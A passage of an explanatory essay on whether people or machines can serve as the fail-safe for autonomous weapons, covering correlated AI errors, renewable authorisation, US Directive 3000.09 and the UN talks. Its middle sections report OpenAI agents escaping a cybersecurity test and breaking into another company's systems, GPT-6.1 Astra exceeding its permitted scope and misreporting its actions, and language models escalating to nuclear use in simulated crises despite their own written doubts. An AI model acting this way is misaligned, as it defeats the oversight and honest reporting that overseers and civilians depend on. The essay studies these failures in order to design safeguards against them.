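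The programs were good, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. In the worst cases, eight failed at once. This happened because different students got the same hard parts of the problem wrong, not because they had copied from each other. A vote among several programs could still be more reliable than a typical single program, but multiplying the error rates greatly exaggerated the benefit.

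Today's AI models have even more in common, since their makers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get less protection than expected.

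These studies used written questions, so the figures for aircraft or vehicles could be quite different. A second model that uses the same radar will receive the same false data even if it reasons differently, so a separate sensor, such as an infrared camera, is probably a better purchase.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an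 accident.

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 per cent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

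The models also failed to act on doubts they had written down, and a machine that notices danger but doesn't stop is no use as a fail-safe. Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

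Payne's account of the worst outcomes is inconsistent. In his main text, he attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to the accident rule, which pushed lesser nuclear actions to the maximum, but in his footnotes he says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. How dangerous the model looks depends heavily on which version is correct.

The study has other limits. Every game had a winner, so a player had little reason to concede. Each pair of models played only six games, no people played for comparison, and much stronger models have appeared since. The models also acted as national leaders, whose job is to defeat a rival, while a fail-safe has to decide whether a report or an order is mistaken.

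Payne summarises one study that included people, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. This is a reason not to assume that a model with general knowledge of war also has an expert's caution, though a model trained for this one job might behave differently.

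### When a machine departs from good instructions

A machine that can depart from wrong instructions can also depart from right ones. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that the model GPT-6 Astra never did.

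The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse, and in September OpenAI shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately report its actions. An armed force can therefore infer little about the next version of a model from a good result for the current one, and would need to repeat its tests after every update.

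The fault seems closely related to persistence, which users want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. In a weapon system, the obstacle might be a supervisor's refusal to let it fire.

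Designers could reduce this danger by allowing flexibility in one direction only. The model could block an attack that a person or a fixed rule had permitted, but separate hardware would prevent it from starting one that neither had permitted. A model that exceeded its authority could then only hold fire too often. This would be a serious fault on a ship under missile attack, but tolerable on a drone hunting for trucks.

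### The case for machine restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a design of roughly this kind in a research project for the US Army. He set it out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its main part, the "ethical governor", stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon:

1. The governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
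2. It checks that the weapon's orders actually require the attack. If they don't, the weapon holds fire.
3. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a different weapon or aiming point that would reduce it. If the harm is still out of proportion, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the cemetery was a protected place.

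A separate part of the design is closer to a fail-safe. After an attack, it compares the actual damage with the estimate. If the damage was worse than expected, the system raises a value that Arkin calls guilt, and it disables more of its weapons as that value rises. A battery with this feature might stop after its first wrong shot, with no person involved, but only if it could detect that the shot was wrong, which the Patriot system could not do.

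Arkin argues that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until someone has clearly attacked, and it feels neither fear nor anger. He also thinks a robot could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the distortion that Fogarty blamed for the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. This seems only partly right, because the same error can occur without stress. If engineers design a program on the assumption that missiles will be common and friendly aircraft rare, it will tend to class doubtful objects as missiles.

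David Omand, the former GCHQ chief, makes a newer version of the case in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*. An officer deciding whether to fire has to weigh the value of the target, the confidence in the intelligence, the likely civilian deaths and the consequences of waiting. Omand thinks commanders could give each factor a weight and a trained AI could apply the weights in the time available. The system would log its reasoning so investigators could examine it afterwards, which is rarely possible when a person decides in three seconds under fire. He expects the system to make fewer errors than people do, but offers no measurements.

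Both proposals deal better with bad decisions than with bad information. Suppose a commander permits attacks only when the chance that a vehicle is civilian is below 1 in 100. If the recognition software wrongly puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 for a civilian bus, the system will approve the attack and record its reasons in detail. Explicit weights also cover only the considerations that somebody has listed.

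### A test against a competent operator

To show that a machine can replace a person as the fail-safe, an armed force would have to test trained crews and the machine in the same simulated scenarios, with the same sensors and the same few seconds to act. The machine would have to run on the computer that the weapon carries. Some scenarios would contain attacks, some only friendly traffic, and some a fault that neither the crews nor the machine's developers had seen before.

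The scoring would have to count more than correct answers, because a machine that always held fire would catch every fault but fail to defend the ship. The testers should record how many wrong shots each side fired before stopping and how many real attackers each let through. They should also include a hostile team that can study the machine between rounds and change the decoys.

Such a test would need many faults. Suppose good crews catch 60 per cent of them, and the testers want to be 95 per cent confident that the machine is no more than 10 percentage points worse. By a standard formula, the crews and the machine would each have to face about 300 faults to give an equally good machine an 80 per cent chance of passing. The faults would also have to be really different from each other. To check this, military testers could borrow a method from ARC Prize's designers, who ask whether a single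 program could solve two of their games while being much shorter than two separate solutions.

Testers would also have to write new faults for each test, because developers will train the next version on any fault they have seen. Even if a machine did as well as human crews on average, it could do its damage all at once, because every copy would probably miss the same faults.

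## Combining fast machine action with human review

A person can't approve each shot from a battery that fires every 2 seconds, but may have time to decide every few shots whether it should keep firing. People first set limits on the area, the duration and the type of target, and the machine picks and fires the shots within those limits. Designers can keep a person involved after that by making the permission to fire expire.

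### Permission that lapses

Under renewable authorisation, permission to fire covers a fixed number of shots or minutes and lapses unless a person renews it. Many trains have a similar safeguard, which applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal at intervals.

If the supervisor is distracted, unconscious or cut off, a weapon that needs its authorization to fire renewed will stop, while one whose supervisor has only a veto will keep firing.

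Suppose a battery fires one missile every 2 seconds, and each approval lets it fire four. The first of the four shots triggers a request for the next approval. A reviewer takes 6 seconds to look at the situation and answer. An approval resets the count to four, and a refusal cancels any remaining shots.

The battery fires at 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds. The approval arrives just after the fourth shot, before the fifth is due at 8 seconds, so the battery never pauses. The fifth shot triggers the next request, and the cycle repeats.

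Now suppose a fault begins just after the approval at 6 seconds, and the battery fires at friendly aircraft at 8, 10, 12 and 14 seconds. The reviewer, who started looking again at 8 seconds, refuses at 14, and the battery stops. The worst case is four wrong shots, as long as the reviewer recognises the fault and sees live information until they decide.

If the reviewer sees only a snapshot taken when the request went out, a fault can spoil up to seven shots. In the worst case, it begins just after the first shot and spoils the next three. The snapshot shows nothing wrong, so the reviewer approves four more, which are also spoiled.

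If the review takes 12 seconds, the battery fires its four shots and then waits, missing the shots due at 8 and 10 seconds. Its rate of fire drops from 30 shots a minute to 20, and firing 20 missiles takes 54 seconds instead of 38. A slow review under renewal therefore reduces the battery's rate of fire, but the worst case is still four wrong shots. If the supervisor had a veto instead and took 12 seconds to react, the battery could fire seven wrong shots.

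The designers could restore continuous fire by letting each approval cover six shots, though the worst case would then rise to six. Fire is continuous only if:

shots per approval × seconds between shots ≥ seconds per review

The table compares the two arrangements for a battery with 20 missiles left when the fault begins.

| The person | Wrong shots with a veto | Wrong shots with renewal |
|---|---|---|
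| Is alert and reacts in 6 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Is alert and reacts in 12 seconds | 7 | 4 |
| Is distracted or unconscious | 20 | 4 |
| Has lost the link | 20 | 4 |
| Believes the targets are hostile | 20 | 20 |

Renewal helps most when the supervisor is absent or overloaded, and gives no advantage over a supervisor who is alert and fast. In the earlier example, one officer had to switch off ten faulty batteries in turn, and they fired 170 missiles before the last one stopped. If each battery had permission for only four shots, the officer could stop all ten by not renewing permission, and they would fire at most 40 missiles.

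The crew of the *Gettysburg*, in the last row of the table, were convinced they were under attack. If permission to fire had needed renewal, their battle watch captain's five minutes without an order would have stopped the ship from firing. But the ship fired only two missiles, so a four-shot permission would have allowed both. Renewal can end a series of wrong shots, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

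Reviewers may also approve out of habit. Suppose they wrongly approve 65 per cent of the time, the rate at which students followed a faulty flight aid. If each decision is independent, a battery with 20 missiles wrongly fires about 10 on average. If instead 65 per cent of reviewers always approve and the rest never do, the average is about 14. Both averages are lower than 20 but much higher than four.

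If the reviewer is distracted during a real attack, the same default leaves the ship undefended after four shots. An enemy can also stop the weapon by jamming the link to a remote reviewer. Renewal therefore suits a drone hunting for trucks better than a ship's last defence against missiles. On a ship, the commander might allow much larger blocks of shots during a mass attack and accept that more mistaken shots could be fired before the next review.

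### Whether the person or the machine leads

Scharre calls a human-machine fighting team a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. He argues that there is no need to choose between people and machines, because the machine can take over operating the weapon while the person remains the moral agent and the fail-safe.

His model is the C-RAM system, in which software blocks fire near friendly aircraft and an operator approves each target. He adds that crews must train to use their own judgement and feel responsible for the result. Otherwise the person will be in the loop in name only, as he thinks happened with Patriot.

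Military thinking largely follows this model. Alexander (2025) observes in *Conscientious Centaurs* that most of the literature and most plans for future operations assume teams of people and machines.

Two philosophers expect the machine to lead instead. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, take their image from the creature with a bull's head and a man's body. Their argument goes roughly like this:

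1. Machines have improved faster at planning and choosing than at moving through mud or loading a gun.
2. It is therefore often easier to replace a commander's judgement than a soldier's hands. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and where to find it.
3. A machine that combines data from many sensors will often know more than the soldier, so a soldier who overrules it may endanger others. Its advice gradually acquires the force of an order.
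4. Armies that accept this will defeat armies that don't.

They suspect that C-RAM and the Phalanx gun are already minotaurs, because an operator who hardly ever contradicts the machine is not really in charge. Neither they nor Scharre report how often operators refuse a shot. That number would do much to settle the disagreement, especially if it were clear how many of the refusals were right.

Sparrow and Henschke also think that putting machines in charge will help prevent friendly fire, one of the harms that Scharre wants a person to limit. Both claims could be true, because machines might make fewer mistakes and people might still keep the remaining ones from multiplying.

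They concede that the contrast is overstated, since it depends on who or what counts as part of the team. A soldier may attack targets that a machine picks, while an officer decides whether the machine should keep picking them. Renewable authorisation relies on this kind of arrangement. The reviewer only has to judge whether the machine should continue, and doesn't have to judge each target better than it does. But step 3 also threatens this arrangement, because a reviewer who has learned that the machine usually has more information has a good reason to approve.

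### What experiments with people and AI have found

Researchers have tested, mostly in civilian tasks, whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

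Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, makes results from such different tasks comparable. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better alone, the team beat both partners (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both effects, using the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

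| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. If so, operators will become worse at correcting a weapon as its targeting becomes better than theirs.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator approves a shot. The studies therefore provide evidence against asking people to approve each choice made by a machine that chooses better than they do. They provide much less evidence about dividing the work, because only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.22), but the margin of error was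 −0.42 to 0.87, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later did a larger analysis of newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap and almost all the studies are different, so it is not clear that teams have become worse.

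Dividing the work was associated with better results this time, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. This is mildly encouraging for renewable authorisation, in which the machine picks the shots and the person judges whether it should continue. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

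The experiments in both analyses measure average performance, but the fail-safe argument is mainly about rare failures that do a lot of damage. Suppose a person adds 40 errors per 1,000 decisions, as in the hotel-review task, and each error is one wrong shot. Suppose the person also limits one shared fault to 50 wrong shots instead of 200, as in the example of the ten batteries. The team fires 110 fewer wrong shots overall, although it is less accurate on an ordinary day. An experiment without a shared fault would record only the 40 extra errors.

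### Grading control by who picks the target

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single form of human control suits every weapon. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Picks the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Picks a target | Approves it before the attack |
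| 4 | Picks and attacks targets | Watches and can stop an attack |
| 5 | Picks and attacks targets | Sets the goals beforehand |

Amoroso and Tamburrini set level 1 or 2 as the default and allow level 3 or 4 only for uses that states have agreed on. Level 4 might be acceptable for shooting down incoming missiles. Level 3 might be acceptable for a target that planners have already chosen, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms need more human control because they are harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so restricted that a person in effect chooses the target.

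The scale grades how someone decides on an attack, not whether anyone can still stop it. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a person is level 1, the highest level of control, even if nobody can recall it. If a bus pulls up beside the tank after launch, that control does not protect the bus. A ship's gun at level 4 involves less human judgement in each shot, but the crew can switch it off.

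The higher levels of human control keep the damage potential low because each attack needs a new decision, and people can take account of what has changed since the last one. At level 4, the weapon carries on until the supervisor notices a change in circumstances, and at level 5 nobody can respond to it. Renewable authorisation falls between levels 3 and 4, since the person approves a short series of shots without seeing each target.

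### Putting the judgement before launch

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that a person is always in the loop if the loop includes designing the weapon, planning the mission and deciding to launch. He criticises Scharre's centaurs, arguing that operators tend to trust the machine and that fast engagements leave them no time to intervene. In his view, the most important human decisions in missile defence already come before the shooting starts.

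His framework has four parts. Operators and planners would need certification for autonomous weapons. Orders would state which commander may release which weapon, and only higher headquarters could approve deeper and more controversial missions. Planners would work through a checklist of limits, including flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. After an unintended engagement, investigators would examine the whole mission, and a shared database would spread the lessons, as already happens in aviation.

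The limit on time without human contact resembles renewable authorisation, but is measured in minutes instead of shots. Whether it works as a fail-safe depends on whether contact requires someone to look at the situation and decide, as a renewal does. An automatic radio signal would show only that the link works.

Deveraux tests the framework on imagined missions. In one, armed drones watch a supply road deep in enemy territory and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, or a bulk fuel vehicle. The framework loses human oversight when the link is poor, because the drones then carry on alone. Deveraux accepts that they may strike without anyone at headquarters knowing.

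This rule may be sensible on the day of launch. But if the enemy army withdraws that night and families start leaving along the same road in groups of cars, the rule will permit attacks on those families. A planner who foresaw this could add a time limit or a ban on attacking civilian cars, but the fail-safe argument is about changes that nobody foresaw. The investigation might protect the next convoy of families, but only if someone discovered the attack on the first.

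In another of Deveraux's missions, a soldier with a tablet supervises a swarm of drones that protects a unit from enemy aircraft. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander may release the soldier from this job because the unit needs everyone who can fight. But friendly aircraft may also be arriving to help, and Deveraux says the drones may struggle to distinguish them from enemy aircraft. As a compromise, renewable authorisation would let the soldier approve ten minutes of automatic defence before joining the fight. The swarm would then stop unless someone returned to the tablet to renew the approval.

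Britain's Brimstone missile could search an area chosen by its operator and pick its own target there. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that limiting the search area was not enough to satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently sought a version that let a person mark the target with a laser.

### Testing whether the reviewer works

All these designs rely on a person to notice that something is wrong, except Deveraux's when the link is down. Deveraux suggests certifying operators partly through evaluated simulated missions, as the Army does for soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes. Testers could also plant faults in these missions to see how well someone reviews a weapon.

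The testers might make the software label a friendly jet as a missile, freeze part of the display or feed in false positions. They should do this in a simulator, not on a live weapon. They would then measure three things:

- the catch rate, or the share of planted faults that lead the reviewer to stop the weapon
- the rate of false stops, or how often the reviewer stops a weapon that is working properly
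- the time to stop, from the first wrong shot until the weapon is silent

A reviewer who refused every request would catch every fault, so the catch rate has to be judged together with the rate of false stops, in which the reviewer wrongly stops a sound weapon. Even a low rate of false stops can mean that most stops are mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a faulty weapon, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of faults and wrongly stops 2 per cent of sound weapons. In 10,000 requests, the reviewer makes 9 correct stops and about 200 false ones, so around 96 per cent of the stops are mistakes. A crew that has seen this may press the reviewer to stop interfering.

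Faults should be as rare in the test as in service, because people miss a larger share of things that seldom appear. If half the requests contained a fault, the reviewer would probably catch a much larger share of faults than in service. However, rare faults make the test longer. If a reviewer catches 36 of 40 faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 77 to 96 per cent. With one fault in every 100 requests, even this rough estimate takes 4,000 requests. At one request every 8 seconds, that is nearly nine hours of continuous firing, which testers would have to spread over many sessions. The reviewer should also have the same other duties as in combat, since people monitor badly when they are busy.

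The time to stop depends more on the slowest responses than on the average. In the design with four shots per approval, a reviewer who usually answers in 6 seconds but takes 12 on every tenth request will interrupt the battery's fire each time they are slow. Designers could use measured response times, rather than guesses, to set the number of shots per approval.

Testers should also call the reviewer away or cut the link without warning, and check that the battery stops after four shots. The counter should be separate from the targeting software, so that one fault cannot disable both. Testers should retest the counter after every change to the software, which Knight Capital failed to do with the counter in its old trading program.

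With these measurements, an armed force could estimate whether a reviewer does more good than harm. In the example with 10,000 requests, suppose each fault would otherwise empty a battery of 20 missiles. Each of the nine correct stops prevents at least 16 wrong shots, for a total of at least 144. Each of the 200 false stops keeps the battery from firing for a while. If a wrong shot and a missed enemy missile do equal harm, the reviewer does more good than harm if fewer than about 72 per cent of the false stops let an enemy missile through. If a missed missile does ten times as much harm, the limit is about 7 per cent.

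## What military rules and the UN talks require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests and trained operators, but it doesn't set the share of faults a reviewer must catch or a limit on wrong shots. Its latest known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Governments have also discussed an international agreement on such weapons for more than a decade at UN talks in Geneva.

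The directive and the UN texts both rely on phrases like "human judgement", which can refer to decisions made at different times. A commander who decides to send armed drones to a valley uses judgement, and so does an operator who later calls one of them back, but only the operator is acting as a fail-safe.

### What the American directive requires

The directive's best-known sentence says that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or say when the judgement has to happen. The breakfast decision might therefore be enough, even if nobody could recall the drones. Other clauses come closer to requiring a fail-safe:

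| Clause | What it requires | Can it stop a weapon that is already failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A design that allows "appropriate levels" of it | Only if the judgement continues after launch |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes within the limits its commander intended, or else ends the attack or asks an operator before going on | Yes, if the failure takes it outside those limits |
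| Controls | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and clear feedback on the system's status | Yes, if an operator notices the failure and can reach the weapon |
| "Governable" AI | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Yes, if someone or something detects the behaviour |
| Testing | Realistic trials, including against an enemy who adapts | No, it makes failure less likely |

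The clause on time and area resembles renewable authorisation, because a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop or get new input from an operator. A drone with no link to its operator cannot get that input, so it must stop. But a battery could fire all 20 of its missiles at friendly aircraft in a minute without breaking either limit. The clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could limit the number of shots, but the directive doesn't require this.

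The "governable" clause in the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 comes closest to a general requirement for a fail-safe. It doesn't specify whether a person or a program must deactivate the system. Under a strict reading, it would rule out an AI-guided drone that nobody can contact and that cannot shut itself down. It may not cover weapons that follow conventional written rules, as Patriot did in 2003.

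The directive allows for complex weapons failing in ways nobody foresaw. Its list of causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It requires designers to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures, but only to "acceptable levels", which it says doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That qualification is sensible for a ship under missile attack, though the directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

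### How fast a supervisor would have to be

The directive's clearest description of a human fail-safe is in its glossary. It defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies a time limit for intervening.

Suppose officials will accept at most two wrong shots from a battery that fires every 3 seconds. Its supervisor then has about 6 seconds to notice the fault, decide and stop the battery. The supervisor in the earlier example took 15 seconds, so that battery would not meet the definition. If ten batteries share a fault and officials will accept ten wrong shots in total, each supervisor has only 3 seconds. Few people could reliably stop a battery that quickly, so the batteries would need an automatic limit as well.

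The directive doesn't require anyone to make this calculation. It also doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have this kind of supervisor, since its definition of an autonomous weapon includes both supervised and unsupervised ones.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the design limits the consequences of failures and that operators have clear procedures for switching the weapon off.

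The most important exemption is for supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or very large attacks, provided that they aim at equipment and not at people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit it in their automatic modes, and both have shot at friendly aircraft. The exemption makes sense if a supervisor is a good enough safeguard, but the experiments on monitoring and automation bias give reason to doubt that. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and controls.

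The exemption also covers networked defences where the weapon is away from the base it protects, so there may be nobody beside it to disable it by hand if a remote command fails.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The design requirements still apply, but senior officials no longer check independently that the weapon meets them, and everyone else is probably working in a hurry.

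A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. After software changes, testers also have to confirm that critical safety features still work. Knight Capital omitted this kind of check when it moved the counter in its trading program. Such checks matter even more for learned software, because its behaviour can change a great deal between versions.

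### Did the Pentagon change the directive in 2026?

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued three memos on AI and data. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as an agenda for adopting AI at "wartime speed". The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) begins with a call to speed up "America's Military AI Dominance".

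The memo did not repeal Directive 3000.09. A primer for Congress by the Congressional Research Service (2026) still presented the directive as American policy on 26 March. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, which suggests it was still in force. But the memo may have affected how strictly officials apply the directive.

A revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April points more clearly towards less human control. The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). It adds that the speed of future wars "may require" completely autonomous systems, which could mean having no supervisor, but warns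 that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

These passages come from a chapter about the future and do not authorise any weapon. A Pentagon official replied that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Aegis and Patriot can attack by themselves in automatic mode, so the official presumably did not count them as AI.

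The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December.

The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires the AI they adopt to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to the fail-safe function than "appropriate levels of human judgment" is, because outcomes can only be monitored after launch. A drone that transmits nothing back could not meet this requirement unless an onboard program counts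 as the monitor. An updated directive that applied this definition could be stricter than the 2023 text.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, feared that it would be weaker. A week after the order, he wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that cutting safeguards or rushing reviews risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also worried about sabotage. If an American weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that had entered service too soon. In the damage formula, the harm from one wrong attack could include the loss of a base, and an enemy could choose the location where the harm would be greatest.

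Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a new command to field these weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A fault shared by identical weapons does the most damage when there are many of them.

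### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over limits on how the armed forces could use them. One of the limits concerned fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, but that they might one day prove important for national defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want to use AI for such weapons, but insisted that it must be free to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes.

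The two statements on human judgement differ more than they seem to. A soldier who launches a drone to hunt for trucks is involved, but the drone is still an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if it picks and attacks the trucks "without further intervention by an operator". Anthropic could therefore object to that drone while the Pentagon truthfully said that a person was involved. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) connects the dispute to this lack of agreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

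Amodei's point about reliability is also weaker than Scharre's fail-safe argument in one respect. It becomes less persuasive as the models improve, whereas Scharre's argument is about the failures that remain in a weapon that is already very reliable.

The June memorandum later required agencies to make sure that no company could disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier with its own off switch could stop thousands of drones at once if it found a fault in the model they were using. But a hacker might find the switch, or the supplier might use it in the middle of a battle for its own reasons. The armed forces have good reason to keep such a switch to themselves, as long as they build one.

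### The text that the UN expert group adopted

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it.

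Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists three main elements of the UN group's report: a description of what an autonomous weapon is, an affirmation that obeying the laws of war requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot obey those laws. The description was probably the easiest part to settle. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), an earlier draft, already defined such a weapon by its ability to identify, select and attack a target without intervention, much as the American directive does.

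The group agreed on the final wording only after several deletions, which the Washington Post described in an article summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. On this account, American and Russian delegates had four things removed:

- a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before the strike
- a requirement that weapons operate "predictably"
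- a requirement that they operate "reliably"
- a provision on the ethics of using AI in combat

Human Rights Watch also says that Russia and the United States weakened the text. This supports the general account but does not confirm each deletion. The organisation campaigns for a treaty that both countries oppose.

The requirement to verify targets matters most for the fail-safe argument. It would have put a person in the loop for every attack on a target picked by AI. A supervisor who trusted the machine could still have approved a wrong shot, as the Patriot operator did with the Tornado, but the weapon could not have kept firing without further approvals. The rule might also have outlawed supervised automatic fire against a mass of missiles, if the software counted as AI, so its opponents had a reasonable military objection to applying it to every weapon. They could have met that objection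 with an exception for missile defence, like the one in the American directive, and kept the rule for attacks on people and vehicles.

Predictability and reliability are mainly about preventing failures, so deleting them does not directly remove a fail-safe. But predictability also helps a supervisor notice when a weapon is misbehaving, which is hard without knowing how it should behave.

Readers differ on how much the remaining words "control and judgement" require. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said they create no new legal standards and do not demand "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is compatible both with having a supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong and with Deveraux's view that decisions made before launch can be enough. A rule that someone or something must be able to stop the weapon after launch would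 settle the matter more directly than any of the deleted words.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol in a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

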